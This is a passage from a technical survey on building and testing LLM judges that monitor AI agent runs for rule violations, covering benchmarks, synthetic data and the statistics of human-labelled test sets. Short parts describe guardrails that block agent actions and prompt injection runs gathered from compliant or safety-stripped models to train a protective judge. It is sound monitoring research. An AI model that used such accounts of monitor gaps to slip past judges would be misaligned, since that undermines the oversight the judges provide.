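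The table compares the judge with models that received the rule and the run in a prompt, without training on the dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 90.5% | 305 ms |
| Trained judge | 4 billion | 90.1% | 23 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not public | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 89.6% | 51 ms |
| Qwen3, the judge before training | 4 billion | 69.0% | 26 ms |
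| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 42.5% | 165 ms |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by 21 points, to about the level of much larger models. But Gemma 3, which needed no training labels, was only half a point less accurate and took 51 milliseconds per verdict. A developer who can run a 12-billion-parameter model would therefore gain little accuracy from the machine labels. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on general categories of harm, flagged nearly everything, so its accuracy was close to the share of violations in the data.

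These figures measure agreement with labels that came mostly from gpt-oss-120B, and agreement with people could be lower. Suppose people are right wherever they disagree with the dataset, which is about 10% of pairs. If the judge repeated all of these errors and added its own, it would agree with people on 80% of pairs. If its errors were unrelated to those in the labels, it would agree on 82%. It could approach 100% only if it disagreed with the labels almost exactly where they were wrong, which is unlikely for a model trained to reproduce them.

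Wen and colleagues split the data by run, so no run had pairs in both the training and test sets. However, each rule appears in 27 pairs on average, so most rules in the test set had probably also appeared in training with other runs.

A second experiment is a better test of new rules. Wen and colleagues trained the judge on four of the five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. They had paired each rule only with runs from its own site, so the fifth site's rules were also new to the judge, except where they were similar to another site's. The judge's average accuracy was 90.8% on the new site and 93.3% on the familiar ones. This is good evidence that the judge transfers to new rules, though GPT-4o had drafted all of them in the same style.

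The judge did less well on data from elsewhere. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other guardrails on four benchmarks of agent safety, where its F1 scores were 26%, 47%, 70% and 79%. On the benchmark with the lowest score, which tests whether a guardrail detects risk building up over many steps, it flagged 22% of the unsafe runs and 67% of the safe ones. These benchmarks define unsafe behaviour by its consequences rather than by a written rule, so they don't test exactly what the judge was trained to do. But the results show that high accuracy on PolicyGuardBench is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of violation.

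Wen and colleagues also used the judge to block a web agent's actions before they took effect. The judge stopped 72% of the proposed actions that broke a rule, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages would fit a rise from 5 to 8 out of 49 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### When a model writes the whole run

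The runs in PolicyGuardBench came from an agent that used websites. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the runs as well. A program picks tools and an environment, and the model then makes up the user's request, the agent's actions and everything the tools return. It writes both safe and unsafe runs, so the developers don't have to search for rare violations. A filter removes near-duplicates, runs with inconsistent tool use, and runs whose content doesn't support their label.

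The next step pairs each run with a rule sheet, which Jiang and colleagues call a policy. Each sheet covers one type of operation, such as sending messages outside the organisation, and contains a title, a short description of its scope and a list of detailed requirements. If no sheet covers a run, the pipeline extends an existing sheet or, for a new type of operation, adds one. The resulting dataset has more than 20,000 runs, each with a rule sheet, a verdict and an explanation.

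Jiang and colleagues report no human labels in this process, but they don't say whether people or models did the filtering and matched the sheets to the runs. People therefore either did no work on the training data or made an unstated number of checks. The test labels came from six benchmarks that other researchers had already built.

### Learning to look up the right rule

A company may have dozens of rule sheets, and putting them all in the prompt for every verdict is slow. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained their judge, RePolicy, to choose which sheets to read. It receives the run and the scope descriptions, then requests up to five sheets in full before giving its explanation and verdict.

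In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent finds the login details in a file and emails them to an outside contractor without asking the user. RePolicy requests the sheet on external messages, which requires the user's confirmation before an agent sends credentials, and labels the run unsafe.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model with 4 billion parameters imitates 5,000 examples of the whole procedure. In the second, it learns by reinforcement from 14,425 runs. It produces 16 answers for each run, and a program scores every answer:

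$$R=0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.3\,R_{\text{sheet}}+0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

Each component is 1 if that part of the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of four kinds of correctly formatted answers:

| Answer | Score | Compared with the average of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
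| Right sheet, right verdict | 1.0 | Above |
| Wrong sheet, right verdict | 0.7 | Above |
| Right sheet, wrong verdict | 0.4 | Below |
| Wrong sheet, wrong verdict | 0.1 | Below |

The judge earns some reward for reaching the right verdict from the wrong rules, though less than for getting both right. The score doesn't check the explanation, so the judge may also give the right verdict for a bad reason.

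To stop the model from memorising where the right sheet usually appears, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the sheets, renumbered them for every run, and mixed in unrelated and invented ones. Without these changes, the mean F1 on the six benchmarks was 87.5% instead of 88.2%.

The second stage increased the share of runs in which the judge requested the right sheet from about 94.4% to 98.5%, and the average number of sheets requested from 1.9 to 3.2. The score gives full credit if the right sheet is among those requested, with no penalty for extras, so part of the improvement may come from requesting more sheets. But the judge chose invented sheets less than 1% of the time, so it wasn't requesting sheets indiscriminately.

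Choosing sheets seems to improve the verdict. A version that skipped this step had a mean F1 of 85.8%. But the experiments used a small, fixed library (the published one has 30 sheets), so they don't show how the judge would handle a sheet added after training.

### Reading the F1 scores

The next table compares RePolicy's F1 on the unsafe class for each benchmark with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 19 other systems on average, and that of a hypothetical judge that flags every run. The hypothetical judge's F1 can be calculated from the share of unsafe runs.

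| Benchmark | Unsafe runs | Flag everything | Before training | Supervised only | RePolicy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 50% | 66.7 | 75.8 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
| R-Judge | 57% | 72.2 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65% | 79.1 | 11.5 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 52.0 |
| ASSEBench | 55% | 70.6 | 61.7 | 82.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| HINTBench | 82% | 90.2 | 84.6 | 94.1 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
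| AgentHazard | 100% | 100.0 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Mean | | 79.8 | 58.5 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 84.2 |

Supervised training on the synthetic runs accounts for 28.5 of the 29.7 points that RePolicy gained. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on average and lowered the result on OpenAgentSafety by more than 9 points.

A judge that flagged every run as unsafe would get a mean F1 of 79.8, higher than 16 of the 19 systems that Jiang and colleagues compared with RePolicy. Unsafe runs make up at least half of every benchmark, and F1 penalises false alarms only lightly when violations are so common. AgentHazard contains no safe runs, so a judge can't raise a false alarm there. RePolicy still leads when AgentHazard is excluded, with a mean of 85.9 against Claude's 82.3.

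The most worrying results are on OpenAgentSafety, where every system in the comparison scored lower than flagging every run would. RePolicy's score implies that it missed at least 30% of the unsafe runs, even if it flagged all 100 safe ones. The benchmark has only 289 runs, but they come from agents that used real browsers, file systems and messaging tools.

The benchmarks also use their own definitions of "unsafe" instead of the rule sheets. The scores therefore show that rules from the library help a judge recognise generally dangerous behaviour, but not that the judge would correctly apply a shop owner's unusual rule about gift cards.

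### Synthetic runs and real failures

A model asked to write a violation may make it too obvious. To break the alcohol rule, it will probably have the agent buy a bottle of wine rather than a gift basket whose alcohol is listed only on a second page. Real failures also depend on slow websites, misleading buttons and misread error messages, which the model would have to invent.

Models that judge the actions of household robots can be much less accurate on real scenes than on synthetic ones. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, built a judge that receives an image of a scene and a proposed action and decides whether the action is dangerous. Their two test sets contained 563 synthetic examples and 329 real photographs. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a general model that had not trained on their data, was correct on 71.8% of the synthetic examples and 49.7% of the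 photographs. The versions with 8 and 235 billion parameters also did about 20 points worse on the photographs. The gap may exist because the people who wrote the real scenes chose harder ones. Even so, a developer who tested only on the synthetic examples would have greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the real scenes.

However, synthetic data let developers change one fact and know how the verdict should change. Choi and colleagues start from scenes such as a robot watering a plant above a power strip. If they remove the power strip, watering the plant becomes safe. It is also safe for the robot to move the power strip instead of watering the plant, but a judge that flags every power strip would get this second case wrong because the power strip is still in the picture.

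People did a limited part of this work. Experts wrote example scenes for 24 kinds of danger, GPT-5.1 expanded them to 2,400, and people checked those for realism. Programs and models then produced variants with images, and another model removed faulty images, leaving 15,100 training examples. That is about six examples per human check, and each check covered a short description, which is much quicker to read than an agent's run. For the test set, five of the researchers created the real scenes and checked each other's labels.

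The same approach would suit the rule that allows at most one cake. A program could replace the second cake in a two-cake run with bread, giving a safe run that otherwise looks the same. It would also have to correct every later page that shows the basket or the total. Choi and colleagues avoid this difficulty because each of their examples is a single moment.

Another option is to collect runs from real agents that misbehave often. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran real agents with simulated tools to produce runs for a judge that protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text the agent reads. They used GPT-4o for the prompt injection runs because such attacks succeed against it fairly often. For openly harmful requests, they used models that are more willing to comply,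 including one whose safety training had been removed.

A program could label many of these runs from the tools the agent called. If the agent used the attacker's tool, the attack had succeeded. This method needs no labels from humans or a teacher model, but it works only when developers know in advance which action counts as a violation. It would work for a ban on deleting files, but not for a ban on revealing confidential plans.

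### What people still do

People have to decide what the rule means. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote detailed rules for how a chatbot should respond to risky requests, then had a language model grade responses against them. They labelled 518 responses by hand to adjust the grader's prompts. A small set of careful labels like this is called a *gold set*. The resulting chatbot balanced safety and usefulness better than one trained on human feedback, with an F1 of 97.1% against 91.7%. A gold set for the alcohol rule should include liqueur chocolates, cooking wine and alcohol-free beer, because a teacher's interpretation of these cases may differ from the owner's.

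In a second arrangement, a model drafts every label and people correct the drafts. Lin and colleagues did this to find the first dangerous step in unsafe runs, so they could measure how early a guardrail intervenes. GPT-5.1 drafted the labels, two people reviewed them independently, and a final decision settled disagreements. The table shows the results for the three benchmarks that came without step labels.

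| Benchmark | Reviewers chose the same step | Within one step | Labels changed by the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% | 8.9% |

Annotators agreed far less often in *LongRCA Bench*. Lin and colleagues asked a more precise question, since the step had to cause a concrete hazard, and they excluded unclear cases from the timing results. But their reviewers also started from the same draft, which may have inflated their agreement, as it may have in *Failure as a Process*.

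Two people look at every run, so this method's human share is 100%. It saves time only if checking a draft label is faster than labelling from scratch, which is also when people are most tempted to trust the draft.

### Measuring deference to the draft

Suppose a model drafts verdicts for 1,000 runs and gets 100 wrong. Two people review all the drafts. Each notices half of the errors, independently of the other, and neither changes a correct draft.

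| | Second reviewer notices | Second reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer notices | 25 | 25 |
| First reviewer misses | 25 | 25 |

The reviewers agree on 950 of 1,000 runs, a high rate. A final decision on the other 50 corrects those labels, but 25 errors that neither reviewer noticed remain among the 950.

Developers can estimate the number of hidden errors from the overlap between the two reviewers' findings. Each reviewer found 50 errors, 25 of them the same, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. This works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. If both accept a persuasive explanation, such as "the agent bought only sweets", they miss the same errors, so their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low.

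A more reliable check is to plant some drafts known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. Reviewers could also give their own verdict on some runs before they see the draft. This takes longer, but it shows whether the draft influences them.

The experiments so far don't settle how serious the problem is. The reviewers for *AgentHorizon*, for example, confirmed every label they checked, but that alone doesn't show whether the labels were very good or the reviewers were too trusting.

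### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A *router* is a rule or model that decides which labels to accept from a machine and which to request from people. Wen and colleagues used a simple router that sent low-confidence pairs to human reviewers. A router's value depends on how well it finds the machine's mistakes.

Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 runs and gets 1,000 wrong. People can label 1,000 runs and make no mistakes themselves.

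| Runs that people label | Errors corrected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| Random runs | 100 | 91% |
| Low-confidence runs, containing 40% of the errors | 400 | 94% |
| Exactly the runs the teacher got wrong | 1,000 | 100% |

With a moderately good router, each human label corrects four times as many errors as it would on a randomly chosen run. But 600 errors remain, all on runs where the teacher's confidence was fairly high.

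Researchers first studied routers on pairs of chatbot responses. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and machine labels, then used the predictions to choose the mixture. The resulting reward models did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained only on human or only on machine labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

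*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to look for probable mistakes in the model-written labels, has people correct them, and repeats the process. It matched the results of full human annotation on two datasets with 6% to 7% of the human work. Both experiments used pairs of short responses, which take seconds to read, rather than agent trajectories. A router for trajectories would save more human time per label, but a missed detail in a long run may not lower the teacher's confidence, so the router could overlook the mistake.

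The rarity of violations also affects which runs are worth sending to people for checking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs break the alcohol rule, and the teacher flags 90 of them along with 5% of the safe runs. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged runs are violations, so training directly on these labels would teach the judge that many safe runs are violations. If people check all the flagged runs, about 6% of the total, they remove the false alarms, but the 10 missed violations stay in the training data labelled as safe.

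### When the student copies the teacher

A student model usually learns its teacher's interpretation of a rule. If the teacher treats liqueur chocolates as ordinary sweets, it labels them all "safe", and the student learns to do the same. A test labelled by the same teacher would then count the student's mistake as a correct answer.

Writing the interpretation into the rule helps with known cases. The filter in *PolicyGuard* was far more accurate with the full policy than with a one-line rule, so a teacher should receive the full text too. For cases that nobody anticipated, developers need labels that people write without starting from a machine draft. Adding a second teacher from another company can reveal some cases where the two disagree, but the labels from both may reflect the common assumption that chocolates aren't alcohol.

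Sun and colleagues limit the teacher's influence by taking each run's label from the task and the tools the agent called. Their teacher, GPT-5.4, writes an analysis of each run and decides whether the agent should proceed, revise its plan or refuse. They also discard the teacher's answer if its decision contradicts the label. This removes clear mistakes, but it may also remove the hardest runs, which the student most needs. Keeping those runs with the correct label but without the teacher's analysis would avoid that loss.

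They also give more weight to answers in which the teacher is confident. The confidence score is the average logarithm of the probability that the teacher gave to each token it wrote:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{\tau=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_T(y_{i,\tau}\mid y_{i,<\tau},x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the run, $y_i$ is the teacher's answer, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Sun and colleagues convert $c_i$ into a weight within fixed limits, so less confident answers get less weight but are not dropped.

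This score mostly measures the teacher's confidence in its wording. Suppose an answer has 299 analysis tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, followed by one token for the decision. If the teacher is almost certain of its decision and gives that token a probability of 0.99, $c_i$ is −0.105. If the teacher is undecided and gives it a probability of 0.5, $c_i$ is −0.107, so the two answers would get almost the same weight. The probability of the decision token alone would reflect doubt about the decision more directly, although it might still be high after a confidently mistaken analysis.

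Sun and colleagues compared the trained judge with the same model before training, using four agents and two kinds of prompt injection. Agents completed 68.6% of their original tasks with the trained judge and 26.4% with the untrained one. Attacks succeeded in 10.4% of cases with the trained judge and 5.5% with the untrained one. The untrained judge blocked more attacks largely by making agents refuse whole tasks, while the trained one more often got them to drop only the harmful part. The comparison measures the effect of the whole training process, so it can't show how much the confidence weights contributed.

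## How many human labels it takes to check a judge

People have to label a test set even if the judge learned from a simulator, its own pseudo-labels or a larger model, because none of these can show whether its verdicts match what people mean by the rule. The size of the test set depends on how rare violations are and how precisely the judge's accuracy must be estimated. Training on 50 labels instead of 5,000 doesn't make the test set smaller. When violations are rare, testing can use most of the label budget.

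### Three calculations

The 89.8% agreement that Wen and colleagues found on 287 relabelled pairs would have been slightly different on another random 287. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If developers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ items, the range extends on each side by a margin of about

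$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.898\times0.102}{287}}\approx0.035$$

The true agreement is therefore probably between 86.3% and 93.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, about 1,150, and a margin of one point takes about 3,500. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a run that an annotator misunderstood, their labels may all be wrong, and the real margin is larger.

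The formula fails for small samples with extreme results. For example, it gives a margin of zero if a judge is right on all 20 test runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many alternatives in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items. For 20 correct verdicts out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

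Recall is much harder to measure than overall agreement. If 1% of runs break the alcohol rule and people label 500 random runs, they should find about 5 violations, with a one-in-eight chance of finding two or fewer. A judge that flags 4 of the 5 has a measured recall of 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%, so the judge could be missing one violation in twenty or more than half of them. Measuring a recall of 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 violations. At a 1% violation rate, people would have to read about 6,000 random runs to find that many, which would take 2,000 hours at 20 minutes per run.

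The third calculation covers a judge that misses nothing in the test. If its true miss rate is $m$, it has a chance of $(1-m)^n$ of catching $n$ violations in a row. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for about 30 or more violations. The table uses the exact formula.

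| Violations tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Random runs to read at 1% prevalence | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 500 | 170 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,000 | 1,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 | 10,000 |

Developers can't avoid this reading by taking their test violations from runs the judge flagged. The judge has already caught all of those, so its measured recall would be 100% no matter how many others it missed.

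### Sampling flagged and passed runs separately

Random sampling uses most labels on obviously safe runs that the judge passed. Developers can instead divide the runs by the judge's verdict, sample each group at random, and weight each group's results by its share of all runs. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*.

In an invented example, a judge for the alcohol rule flags 600 of 10,000 runs and passes 9,400. People label 500 runs:

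| Group | Runs | Labelled | Violations found | Runs per label | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 150 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 350 | 3 | 26.9 | 81 |

The estimated total is 401 violations, which gives a prevalence of 4%, a precision of 53% (320 of 600) and a recall of 80% (320 of 401). Without the weights, the same labels would give a prevalence of 17% and a recall of 96%, because the sample heavily over-represents flagged runs.

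The estimate of precision improves most. Its margin of error is 8 points with 150 flagged runs, compared with 18 points with the 30 or so in a random sample of 500. The estimate of recall improves little, because it depends on the three violations found among the 350 passed runs. That count is compatible with anything from about 17 to 230 missed violations among all the passed runs, and so with a recall between 58% and 95%. A random sample would have found about four missed violations and given a similar range.

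Developers can also measure recall better by grouping the passed runs by the judge's score and sampling each group separately. Suppose the 1,000 passed runs with the highest scores contain 60 of the 80 missed violations. Labelling 130 of those runs and 220 of the other 8,400 would estimate the number of missed violations as precisely as 620 labels spread evenly over all the passed runs. Grouping helps much less if the judge is confident about most of the runs it wrongly passes, because those runs then have low scores.

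### Test sets chosen by active learning

Active learning selects runs that are unusually hard or unusually likely to contain violations, so rates measured on them don't apply to ordinary runs. The test ads in the Google study had the same problem.

Weights can correct for this if developers know the chance $\pi_i$ that the selection rule had of picking each run. The estimated number of violations is then

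$$\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation that the rule had a one-in-two chance of picking counts as 2, and one with a one-in-fifty chance counts as 50. The weights fail if the rule always takes the 500 most uncertain runs, because every other run then has a chance of zero and no label represents it. Every run needs some chance of selection, and the chance shouldn't be tiny, because a single unexpected violation with a weight of 1,000 would dominate the estimate.

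The chance of an item being picked for labelling is harder to work out when each choice depends on earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining judges with human labels assume a fixed sampling scheme, though recent extensions allow adaptive sampling. Setting aside a random test set before active learning begins avoids the problem.

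Annotators can also bias a random sample by skipping runs that are too long or confusing. If the skipped runs contain more violations, the labelled ones understate prevalence. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of bias on house-price data in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. When a label's value affected whether it was missing, all the methods they tried gave biased results, including an analysis of the human labels alone.

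### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Once developers have a judge, its verdicts on unlabelled runs cost almost nothing, so developers can measure the share it flags very precisely. That share can differ from the true violation rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to estimate the difference and subtract it.

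Let $f$ be the judge's verdict, with 1 for a violation, and $Y$ the human label. With $N$ unlabelled runs and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate of prevalence is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

The $\tilde X_j$ are the unlabelled runs and the $X_i$ are the labelled ones. The first term is the share of unlabelled runs that the judge flags. The second is the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the labelled runs, which is negative if the judge flags too many. The result is correct on average however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled runs are a random sample from the same source and the judge didn't train on them.

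Suppose people label 500 more runs, chosen at random, to check the judge that flags 6% of 10,000 runs. The judge flags 30 of the 500, 14 of them wrongly, and misses 4 violations, so people find 20 violations. The judge therefore over-counted by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate of the violation rate is 6% − 2% = 4%.

The labels alone also give 4% here, because the judge flagged the same share of both sets. The two estimates differ when the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative. If the judge had flagged only 25 of the 500 (5%) and people had found 16 violations, the labels alone would give 3.2%. PPI would give 6% − 1.8% = 4.2%, because the judge flagged a larger share of the 10,000 runs than of this sample.

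Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With 10,000 unlabelled runs, the first part of the variance is very small. The second is small only if people and the judge usually agree. In the example, the variance is 0.0564/10,000 + 0.0356/500, which gives a margin of 1.7 points. The labels alone have a variance of 0.0384/500, which gives the same margin, so the 10,000 verdicts haven't helped. The judge makes so many mistakes that correcting them adds as much variance as its verdicts remove.

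Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\big(\bar f_N-\bar f_n\big)$$

Bars denote averages over the labelled ($n$) or unlabelled ($N$) runs. A weight of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Developers estimate the best weight from the data. It is about 0.5 here, and falls towards 0 when the judge is useless. The table compares ways of using the 500 labels.

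| Method | Margin on prevalence | Random labels needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | 1.7 points | 500 |
| Random sample, original PPI | 1.7 points | 500 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 1.3 points | 810 |
| 150 flagged and 350 passed runs, weighted | 1.1 points | 1,300 |

Stratified sampling does better than PPI++ because it uses the judge's verdicts to choose which runs people read. PPI++ is more useful when people have already labelled a random sample, or when they need to use the same labels to test several judges that flag different runs.

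### When the judge saves labels

Chen and colleagues show that, with a large unlabelled pool, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. A judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.5 halves the number needed.

For yes-or-no verdicts, $\rho^2$ depends on prevalence as well as on the judge. The judge in the first section's invented example had a recall of 80% and flagged 6.3% of safe runs. With those two rates held constant, the savings are:

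| Prevalence | $\rho^2$ | 1,000 labels become |
|---|---|---|
| 42.4%, as in the benchmark of Wen and colleagues | 0.57 | 430 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 710 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 920 |

The method therefore saves least when violations are rare and labels are most expensive. At 1% prevalence, most of this judge's flags are false alarms, so a flag carries little information. If the judge flagged only 0.2% of safe runs, $\rho^2$ would rise to 0.64. To save test labels on a rare violation, a developer should first reduce false alarms.

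Arawjo's simulations suggest that PPI is worth using from a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4, where it gives the precision of about 1.5 times as many human labels, and that a judge with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2 isn't worth using for PPI. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test, with 15 as the minimum. Thirty is too few when violations are rare, because at 4% prevalence 30 random runs contain only about one violation.

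A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. If the judge and the human labellers agree on all 30 runs, the measured error and its variance are both zero, and PPI calculates its interval as if the judge never made mistakes. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed violation. These items widen the interval without changing the estimate.

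Developers often want to know recall rather than prevalence. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to recall and the false alarm rate. The extended method needs substitutes for the missing human labels, and these can't be the verdicts of the judge being tested. Measured against its own verdicts, the judge would have 100% recall on every sample, so the correction would always be zero. A second model could supply the substitute labels if its verdicts correlate well with people's.

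Another type of correction uses error rates that developers have already measured. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the judge's verdict as a noisy measurement of the human label. If the judge flags a share $q$ of runs, the standard correction for such measurements is

$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{q-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

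With $q$ at 6%, a false-alarm rate of 2.9% and a recall of 80%, the result is again 4%. The error rates can come from a balanced test set, provided they also hold for ordinary runs. If the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs is actually 1.9%, the true prevalence is 5.2%, so an error of one point in that rate changes the result by more than one point.

### Reused labels and uncorrected verdicts

If developers estimate a judge's error on runs it was trained on, the correction is too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their housing example the intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Arawjo extends the warning to runs that developers only read to help them reword the judge's prompt.

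Reserving some labels for training is a real burden when there are only 200. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes a method that reduces this burden, called *cross-prediction*. Developers could divide the labels into five groups, train a judge on four and measure its errors on the fifth, then repeat this with each of the other groups held out. Every label is then used for both training and correction, but no judge is tested on its own training data. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than reserving part of the labels for training.

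Comparisons between two agents need the correction even when the judge agrees well with people, because the judge can make more errors on one agent than on the other. Suppose both agents break the rule in 4% of runs, but the judge flags 6% of the first agent's runs and 7% of the second's because the second writes longer records. With 10,000 runs each, a standard test would find a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004) where none exists, and more runs would make this false result look more certain.

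High agreement doesn't rule this out. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, but standard tests on its verdicts still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The error can also hide a real difference. In another simulated example, a judge gave long texts higher scores, and its scores showed no difference between two versions of a writing assistant. With 15 human labels per version, the correction put the version with shorter texts ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

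Developers need a new correction whenever they replace the judge, even with a newer version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the 4-billion model was a robust improvement over the next smaller one. The human labels remain valid, so developers can test the new judge without further labelling if nobody has used those labels for tuning.

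### What accuracy means when experts disagree

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct. Krause and Chang don't make that assumption, so they avoid precision and recall, which both need a true answer. They use kappa instead and treat the experts' agreement with each other, about 0.8 on both tasks, as the ceiling for a model.

Two experts can have a kappa of 0.8 and still disagree considerably about rare violations. If they read the same 10,000 runs and each marks 100 as violations, a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on only about 80 of them. Measured against the second expert, the first has a recall of 80%. A judge with the same recall may be doing as well as a human colleague, or it may be missing violations that both experts consider obvious. Developers can check this by calculating the judge's recall on just the 80 runs that both experts marked.

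Whether 0.8 is a ceiling depends on why the experts disagree. If they make independent mistakes and each run has a true answer, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.89 with either expert, because only the expert would be making mistakes. If they read the rule differently, a judge could match the first expert perfectly and still have a kappa of only 0.8 with the second. A higher score with one expert would then show that the judge has learned that expert's interpretation.

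### Second opinions or new runs

With a fixed number of verdicts to buy, developers can have one person read each run or have two people read half as many. For an average such as prevalence, the variance with $n$ runs and $k$ verdicts on each is

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between runs and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variation between people who read the same run. A second verdict reduces only the second part, while a new run reduces both. In a test set with 40% violations and a kappa of 0.8, 500 single verdicts give a margin of 4.3 points, and two verdicts on each of 250 runs give 5.8 points. New runs are the better purchase here.

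Averaging can't remove a consistent mistake, though, and labelling mistakes distort measured recall more when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are violations, and the annotator finds them all but also marks one safe run in 200, about 50 in total, as a violation. A perfect judge would flag only 100 of the 150 marked runs, so its measured recall would be 67%. Having a second annotator check just the 150 marked runs would add 1.5% to the labelling and remove most of the false violations.

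Rechecking only the runs where judge and annotator disagree can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because any label that changes moves towards the judge's verdict. Mistakes that the two share go unchecked. To avoid this bias, people should also recheck a random sample of the runs where judge and annotator agree, without seeing either verdict.

### Ambiguous rules and careless annotators

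Carelessness and ambiguity both cause disagreement, but they need different remedies. An annotator who carelessly misses a bottle of wine on step 60 of a long run corrects the label when someone points it out. Two people who disagree about liqueur chocolates have both seen the chocolates, and each will probably give the same verdict again next week. Careless mistakes are scattered across many kinds of run, whereas ambiguity produces disagreements about the same kind of case.

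Developers can separate the causes of disagreement by giving annotators some runs twice, several weeks apart, and by asking them to name the step and the part of the rule behind each verdict. If two annotators name different steps, one of them may have missed something. If they name the same step but disagree on the verdict, the rule probably needs clarifying.

A majority vote corrects most careless errors. If three people are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if 40% of annotators count liqueur chocolates as alcohol, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators will mark a run involving them as a violation 35% of the time. Two identical runs can then get opposite labels depending on who read them, so no judge can predict both labels.

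In that case, the shop's owner has to decide what the rule means and add the decision to it. People then need to relabel only the runs with liqueur chocolates. Until the owner decides, developers can report the judge's accuracy on the clear runs and the share of runs that the rule doesn't settle.

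## What happens when an agent is trained against the judge

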